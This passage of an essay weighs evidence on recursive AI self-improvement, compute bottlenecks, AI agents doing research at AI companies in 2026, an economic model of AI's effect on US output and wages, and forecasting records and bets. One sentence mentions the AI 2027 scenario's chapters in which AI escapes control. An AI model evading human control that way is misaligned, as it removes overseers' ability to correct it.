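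In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 41 months, so some limit missing from the equation must take effect before then. In the second case, AI keeps improving, but ever more slowly. Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers could still matter a great deal, because it would raise S all at once and make progress jump before it gradually slowed.

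### How hard the next idea is to find

Economists can estimate r from historical data, from when people did the research. If the technology (A) and the research effort (S) have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that r equals A's growth rate divided by S's.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity was falling across the range of industries, products and firms it studied. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This decline doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement. Over roughly 45 years, chip density doubled about 22 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, so r, the number of doublings in density per doubling of researchers, is about 5. That figure is too high for a laboratory that adds AI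 researchers without buying more equipment, because the paper bases its measure of research effort on total research spending, including equipment.

Estimates for AI software are lower. The table shows several that Tadepalli (2026) collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with Tadepalli's own estimate in the last row.

| What researchers were improving | Central estimate of r | Range |
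|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computing needed to run AI at a given standard | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The figures for image recognition and language models come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses that research to estimate how fast progress could accelerate. It averages the earlier paper's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a φ of −0.01, and starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months AI software would be improving ten times as fast as today.

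A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although researchers surely duplicate some of each other's work. Computing power was growing rapidly at the same time, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Some software improvements, including the design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale than at small scale. The research organisation Epoch AI adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

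The value of λ matters even if r is correct. With a λ of 0.5 and a φ of 0.64, r is still 1.39, but a tenfold acceleration takes about 44 months instead of the 17 in the original calculation. Software also has to improve more than ten-million-fold along the way, rather than about 360-fold, and AI could easily reach some physical limit first.

### Two conditions for an explosion

The calculation also assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and applies the task model to AI laboratories. Research consists of many essential tasks, some of which only people can do, and the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress then keeps accelerating only if two things improve fast enough:

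- **Capability**, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it rises too slowly, the human tasks become weak links.
- **Efficiency**, the amount of work AI gets from each chip on the tasks it can do. If it rises too slowly, newly automated tasks merely spread the same computing power more thinly.

Efficiency is close to the threshold. Tadepalli estimates that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4 times a year, which gives the 1.07 in the table. The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. That percentage depends on the width of the range chosen for each input, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more reliable result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint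 in 80 percent of the simulations.

I trust the capability figure less. It is based on METR's measure of task length and on the assumption that AI can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. In the model, each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. But some short tasks are hard. A senior researcher may need only an hour to decide which of three projects to abandon, and the model would count that decision as easier than a day of routine programming.

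In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model feedback loops that extend beyond software. In their model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy spends more on research. Growth explodes if these two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that, through software research alone, a 10 percent improvement in AI software leads to another of 8 percent, then 6.4 percent, and so on, with the gains shrinking each round. If better software also leads to better chips and more research spending, and these add 3 percentage points to the second round, the sequence becomes 10, 11, 12.1 percent and progress accelerates.

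So r for software can be below 1 while the whole system still explodes. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produced infinite growth within six years. Essential human tasks did not prevent this as long as automation advanced fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and nobody has good data on it. The six years also begin when software research is fully automated, not today.

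### Chips, experiments and waiting

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If experiments account for two thirds of what research requires and the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research output by only about 26 percent. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, accounting for the chips that experiments need lowers one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r by a factor of about three, to below 1.

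The result depends on whether clever researchers can make progress with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, researchers can easily substitute for computing power. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, a second version applies, in which researchers hardly can and a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. Laboratories already predict some results from very small models, but a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

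An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already too scarce to run all the experiments researchers have waiting. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power those models used in one type of training fell by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

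Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers there are. A large training run can last three months or more. In the first worked case above, the sixth doubling takes about two months, so a laboratory that needed a training run that long for every doubling could not keep up by that point. It could avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model or by getting several doublings from one run.

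In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard equation ignores limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If λ is 0.6, the equation implies that ten thousand times as many researchers would make progress 250 times as fast, and that enough researchers could achieve anything in ten minutes. In reality, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers need a way to divide up the work and combine what they find. Better tools can raise these limits, but someone has to invent those tools too.

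If the tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an r above 1 still leads to an explosion. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer or not happen at all, even with r above 1. The numbers of researchers involved are far outside past experience. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models.

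### What AI did in research in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from the AI companies, which benefit from seeming ahead but also publish some unflattering figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

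Anthropic tests each new model's research skill by giving it a program that trains a small AI and asking it to make the program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It scored results on a scale from 0 percent, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people worked, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people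 chose the problem and the scoring, and the method they found did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

By August, agents at Anthropic were completing 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent in March, according to figures cited by Chan and colleagues. At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 working days for each day a person in the research organisation worked. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

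When AI makes researchers faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller amount. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that speeding up people's work fivefold would be enough.

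Suppose that speeding up people's work by a factor of u speeds up progress by a factor of u^x. Redwood's guess implies an x of 0.43, so a fourfold gain would make AI progress about 80 percent faster. If Anthropic's estimate means a fortyfold gain, x is 0.19, and the same fourfold gain would make progress only 30 percent faster. Either effect would be large, but still far from the tenfold acceleration in Chan's calculation. Some of the remaining delay comes from people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic.

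### Research without a clear test of success

In most of these successes, the agents had a score they could try to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two finished but unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Narayanan and Kapoor announced the result in August under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

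Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer an answer that resembles their own. But their judgement is probably more informative than ordinary peer review, which some AI work has already passed. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a team of six agents attempt four research papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed. The fourth passed review at a new conference that required AI systems to be the lead authors. The agents tended to fall back on familiar methods from their training data, and drifted from the plan when it became difficult to carry out. Newer models may do better.

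Narayanan gave a general explanation for such failures in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*. He thinks people confuse four dimensions of progress, none of which implies any of the others:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor
- humanlike AI, which matches people across a range of mental abilities
- economically transformative AI, which can do a wide range of valuable work
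- superintelligence, which people expect to achieve things like curing cancer

Narayanan says even the first of these is vague. It could mean a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, which researchers have had for years, or it could mean replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects AI to do well where it can check its results, such as making models faster and cheaper to run, and badly where it can't. His main example of the second kind is creativity, because he said language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect apparently unrelated fields, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

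That remark is out of date for mathematics. In 2026, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them in the months after the talk. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem is much more significant than the solution to a puzzle in a narrow area. Narayanan had called his ideas about creativity hypotheses that needed testing, and this one failed an important test.

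His distinction between checkable and uncheckable work has held up better. A mathematician or a computer can check a finished proof, however much imagination it took to find. AI research includes both kinds of work. Anyone can measure whether a new method trains a model faster, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Anthropic replies that great insights in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also reports early signs that AI's judgement is improving. It compared the next steps suggested by AI with those people took in 129 research sessions where the person had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model preferred the AI's step 51 percent of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time when it came from the best model of April 2026.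 Because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, this doesn't show that AI has better judgement than its researchers.

Narayanan also concedes that self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, and efficiency is the condition most likely to fail in Tadepalli's model. If AI can meet it, an explosion depends on whether AI also takes over the uncheckable parts of research, or whether people can do those parts quickly enough to keep up with millions of AI assistants. The open-ended case studies are evidence that people still have to do those parts, but not that people will always have to.

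### From faster AI to a faster economy

AI could improve explosively without the economy growing explosively. As long as AI is a small part of firms' costs, making it cheaper saves them little, just as cheaper power saved large factories little. Faster AI progress raises growth much more if it lets AI do new kinds of work. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all production would greatly raise growth, for the reasons in the Solow model. They also conclude that automated research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it alone. In the Anthropic Institute's economic model, faster innovation likewise has only a small effect on growth.

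An explosion in AI software could eventually reach the rest of the economy, as in the model by Davidson and colleagues, but the delay might be several years or several decades, in large part because physical trials are slow. An AI agent can test a change to a training program in minutes, but experiments on cells and clinical trials take much longer. Better AI could help by choosing more promising drugs, so that fewer trials fail, and by helping to design robots that run more experiments at once.

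Evidence on the first step could come fairly soon, though mostly from inside a few companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that existing measures may not be enough to detect or rule out an explosion in advance, and that outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how much research AI does, how fast efficiency improves, and how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. The spending data would help to estimate r properly.

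Experiments could help too. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. If 10,000 agents achieve little more than 1,000 do, the limit on working in parallel is already close. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power, which would show how far good researchers can make up for having less of it.

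Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI efficiency doubles about every nine months. If the doubling time fell to six months and then to four, while laboratories added people and chips no faster than before, that would be strong evidence of feedback. A single drop would not be enough, because handing more research to AI can speed up progress for a while even if r is below 1. If AI agents did nearly all the research and the doubling time still got longer, the case for a software explosion would be weak.

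Better evidence about the economy would come from industries that use AI but don't make it. Signs that AI progress was spreading would include faster growth in their total factor productivity, shorter development times for drugs and materials, and rapidly falling robot prices. If AI software improved a hundredfold within two years and none of these measures had changed five years later, Narayanan would be right that the main obstacles to growth are outside the laboratory.

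## Comparing the views in one economic model and against past forecasts

Rival views of AI are hard to compare because each makes its own assumptions. Korinek and colleagues use those assumptions as inputs to a single model of the American economy from now until 2030, so people who disagree can enter different numbers and compare the results. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the model in September 2026. Anthropic benefits if people believe AI will be powerful. However, the economists attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they took comments on a draft from outsiders such as Daron Acemoglu and Benjamin Moll, who expect less from AI than the company does.

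### Five inputs and three scenarios

The model is a task model with σ at 0.5, so tasks that AI can't do hold back total output. AI affects only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Five inputs describe AI:

- **Reach** is the share of people's work that AI can affect, weighted by pay.
- **Use** is how often people or firms actually use AI for that work.
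- **Gain** is how much more productive AI makes the work.
- **Automation** is the share of AI use in which AI does the task alone.
- **New tasks** is the number of tasks for people that appear for each one AI takes over.

Other inputs set how easily laid-off workers find jobs in a different occupation. The three scenarios use these settings for 2030 and produce these results:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
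|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
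| Other wages compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are changes in logarithms, so they slightly understate fast growth. The 15.4 percent in the last column is 16.6 percent as an ordinary percentage increase.

Reach, use and gain multiply one another:

rise in total factor productivity ≈ 0.6 × reach × use × gain,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain is also a logarithm (0.30, 0.45 or 0.80). This gives 0.7 percent in the modest scenario and 14.4 percent in the extreme one, which is 20 times as much, although no single input is more than three times as large. Putting any one of the three back to its modest value cuts the extreme gain to between 5 and 6 percent. The extreme scenario therefore needs AI that is very able, widely used and very productive, all within about three years.

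Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, left most of this out when he told the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, he said the figure was "implicated by the technology continuing to get better". In the model, productivity also depends on how much people use AI. If AI had the extreme scenario's reach and gain but people used it for only 20 percent of the work it could do, productivity would rise by about 5 percent.

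Someone who thinks of AI as the next electricity would set the model roughly this way, with high reach and low use. Someone who expects AI to replace human labour would set both high, put automation near 100 percent and assume no new tasks. The comparison with computing falls between the modest and substantial scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* likens the modest scenario to the internet, but that scenario adds only 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2030, less than half of what computing and communications added in the late 1990s.

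The modest scenario may also understate how much AI is used at work. In it, AI does or assists with 4 percent of work in 2030, whereas American workers reported in August 2026 that 5.3 percent of their hours already involved AI. The two figures measure different things, since Korinek and his co-authors count work that AI only assists at half weight and ignore tasks where people rarely use it. That is partly why they start from 1.4 percent in mid-2026. Still, some of the economists who reviewed the draft thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

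### Tracing the substantial scenario

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of work and people use it for 40 percent of that, so it does or assists with 12 percent of all work. Each task done with AI, such as reviewing a contract, costs about 36 percent less than before. Total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent as a result.

GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest. AI does three quarters of the 12 percent on its own, so 9 percent of people's work moves to machines. New tasks bring back about 2 percent. Firms need computers and other equipment for the work that machines take over, so the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been. The extra capital adds about five and a half points to GDP, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a point.

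Firms then need fewer cognitive workers. Employment in those jobs falls by 3.9 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, while employment in all other jobs rises by 4.6 percent. Office workers who lose their jobs can't immediately become electricians, so unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. Electricians and builders gain because demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer and, in the model, AI does none of that work.

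### Why wages depend on the supply of capital

Average wages rise in all three scenarios, but this depends on an assumption that has little to do with AI's abilities. The productivity gain is shared between workers and the owners of capital:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ productivity gain.

In the substantial scenario, the productivity gain is 2.9 percent. Firms want more equipment than suppliers can provide at the old price, so its rental price rises by 4.6 percent. The higher price takes up 1.8 points of the gain and leaves 1.1 points for workers, which raises average wages by a little under 2 percent. If the rental price had risen by more than about 7 percent, wages would have ended up lower than without AI. In the full simulation, which adds unemployment and faster research, wages rise by 2.1 percent.

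The assumption that decides the matter is how much extra capital investors supply when its rental price goes up by 1 percent.

| Extra capital for a 1 percent higher rental price | Average wages, substantial scenario | Average wages, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (the main assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| As much as firms want | +5.6% | +30.1% |

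Nobody has measured this number for AI. Korinek and colleagues chose 3, half the long-run value in earlier work by Moll and two co-authors. They concede that historical saving rates would imply a lower number over five years, but argue that investors worldwide pay for computers and that suppliers can build them in a year or two. A long shortage of chips or electric power would move the economy towards the top row.

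Even in the main extreme scenario, workers as a group earn only 0.5 percent more in total than they would without AI, while the income of capital's owners rises by 81 percent. Cognitive workers lose mainly pay or mainly jobs, depending on how fast their pay adjusts. If it adjusts immediately, it falls by 42 percent and their unemployment stays low. If it hardly adjusts, those still employed keep their pay, but 24 percent of cognitive workers are out of work. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, just over a third of the economy's gain, would make up for cognitive workers' losses.

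Less productive automation would make it much harder to compensate cognitive workers. In one variation, AI has the same reach, use and gain as in the substantial scenario, but 90 percent of its use is automation, no new tasks appear and capital is scarce. GDP is still 7.2 percent higher, but keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been takes 84 percent of that increase.

### What the model leaves out

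The model has no robots, which matters most for builders and care workers, who seem to do best in it. They earn a third more in the extreme scenario because their labour is scarce and machines can't replace it. With capable robots, their wages could fall too, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

The model also leaves out weak demand. Firms in it sell everything they produce, however many people lose their jobs, so the figure of 11.9 percent unemployment in the extreme scenario is probably too low. Recessions, financial crises, political opposition and catastrophic risks are also left out, so the model can't represent the view of AI as an actor with its own goals or as an institution that shifts power.

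The model cannot produce a growth explosion from recursive self-improvement either. Research gets a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. By 2030 the stock of ideas in the extreme scenario is just 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Anyone who expects AI to improve itself has to enter the effect by hand as a larger gain. They can then use the model to work out what follows from that belief, but not to judge whether it is reasonable. More than one reviewer thought the model understated how much AI could speed up technological progress, and the economists call their figure a likely lower bound.

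The economist Diane Coyle raises a more basic objection in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She argues that economists almost always ask how much more AI will let people produce, and seldom what the extra output will be for. In her view, growth comes from meeting human needs, so a discovery adds to growth only to the extent that people value it.

Coyle's examples are technologies that became essential and then came to make up only a small share of the economy. Europe's scribes may have produced 50,000 manuscripts a year, and within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books. Today printing is about 0.5 percent of British GDP, and electricity generation about 2 percent. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the time a person had to work to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to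 under half a second. She expects cheap AI to shrink as a share of the economy in the same way, while more of the value comes from trust and human relationships.

The model already includes part of this. With σ at 0.5, spending shifts away from whatever gets cheaper, so a huge increase in cheap cognitive work doesn't make the whole economy grow by as much. But the model uses a single fixed number for how people respond to low prices and doesn't account for what they will want next. Its measured gain per task will overstate AI's value if AI mostly produces unneeded reports, and could miss most of the benefit if AI finds a treatment for dementia. Coyle doesn't offer a growth forecast of her own, so her argument is a reason to doubt precise figures but doesn't show whether they are too high or too low.

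### What forecasters expect

A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that most experts would choose inputs well below the extreme scenario's. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI industry staff, AI policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours. They gave one forecast for the future they expected and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress.

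In the rapid case, by the end of 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives median forecasts and combines the two groups of AI specialists, as the researchers usually do.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 69 | 52 | 38 | 401 |
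| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same with rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same with rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative than those for 2025–29, because the earlier period ends before AI has to reach the rapid level. Fifteen years after machines overtake people at most tasks, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent a year, close to the rate of the postwar boom. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI that does only cognitive work produces growth more than four times as fast. The economists were cautious mainly because they expected AI to spread slowly, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from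 about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if AI advanced rapidly.

The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. Economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average, and their combined forecast for that case gave a one in ten chance that growth would exceed roughly 8 percent in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If so, further AI breakthroughs alone will not settle the disagreement. Although the researchers invited 4,866 experts, the samples are small. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers corrected for this by reweighting.

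The Anthropic Institute also surveyed the public, but about AI instead of growth. In August 2026, it asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do and how much people would use it. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of eight tasks by 2030, to do or assist with 40 percent of the work it could do, and to cut the time for a suitable task by a third. Opinions varied widely, with 39 percent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never would.

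When the economists ran individual respondents' answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI. That implies average growth of about 3.7 percent a year between 2025 and 2030, but members of the public in the Chicago survey said 2.4 percent when asked for the growth rate directly. The two sets of answers came from different people at different times, and AI had advanced in between. Even so, the gap suggests that people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or that they expect obstacles the model omits.

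### Whose forecasts have been right so far

People who expected rapid progress have made the most accurate forecasts of AI's abilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

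| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| When AI would solve a major open mathematical problem | About 2054 (AI researchers' median) | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks using AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
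| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and not every group did badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that its respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. The largest errors in Todd's list come from 2026 and from mathematics, where Todd himself had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027.

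*AI 2027* has one of the better records on this list. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. That figure measures progress in AI's abilities and revenue. It doesn't mean that the scenario's later chapters, in which AI transforms the economy and escapes control, are 70 to 90 percent likely.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will get much better quickly, which he thinks was clearly correct, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which he doesn't see happening yet. Technologists have confused the two before. Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would let the American economy grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares this forecast with growth from 2002 to 2024, which averaged only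 about 2 percent even though chips kept improving.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which is some evidence for slow diffusion. Superforecasters correctly predicted ordinary growth, but they expected AI progress to be slow and it was fast. The link between AI's abilities and national output has therefore been weaker than their forecasts implied, at least in the short run.

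This is a small point because people who expect explosive growth mostly expect it later. In the Anthropic Institute's model, nearly all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. An unrelated economic shock could hide the early signs in GDP, so those three measures are likely to be informative before GDP is.

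### A public bet on explosive growth

In August 2026 Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 that explosive growth would not arrive soon, against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count, and only humans count toward the population. At these stakes, MacAskill's side should expect to profit if it puts the chance of such growth above 20 percent, and Moll's side if it puts the chance below that. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

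The bet is a good test of the claim that AI will replace most human labour and cause explosive growth within a few years. In the extreme scenario, GDP per person would grow by about 16 percent in the year to January 2030, and Moll would lose almost as soon as the figures came out. Growth in the modest and substantial scenarios is far below the bet's threshold.

The bet can't distinguish between the other views, because people who compare AI to electricity, to computing or to automation with weak links all expect Moll to win. He would also win if growth were much faster than the 4 to 5 percent a year that he and Imas suggest as a baseline. Growth of 14 percent in every year from 2029 to 2033 would nearly double income per person without triggering a payment. Moll would also win if AI caused a catastrophe, or if explosive growth began in 2035.

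A win for Moll would therefore change the odds much less than a loss. Suppose an optimist gives explosive growth by 2033 a 30 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. The optimist's probability of explosive growth is six times the sceptic's, but the sceptic's probability of no explosive growth is only about 1.4 times the optimist's (0.95 / 0.70). If explosive growth doesn't happen by 2033, neither has much reason to change their mind about the 2040s.

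A bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders covers more of that later period. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if, in any year before 2043, world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent. The energy condition is useful because an explosion in physical production would need power even if it hardly showed up in GDP.
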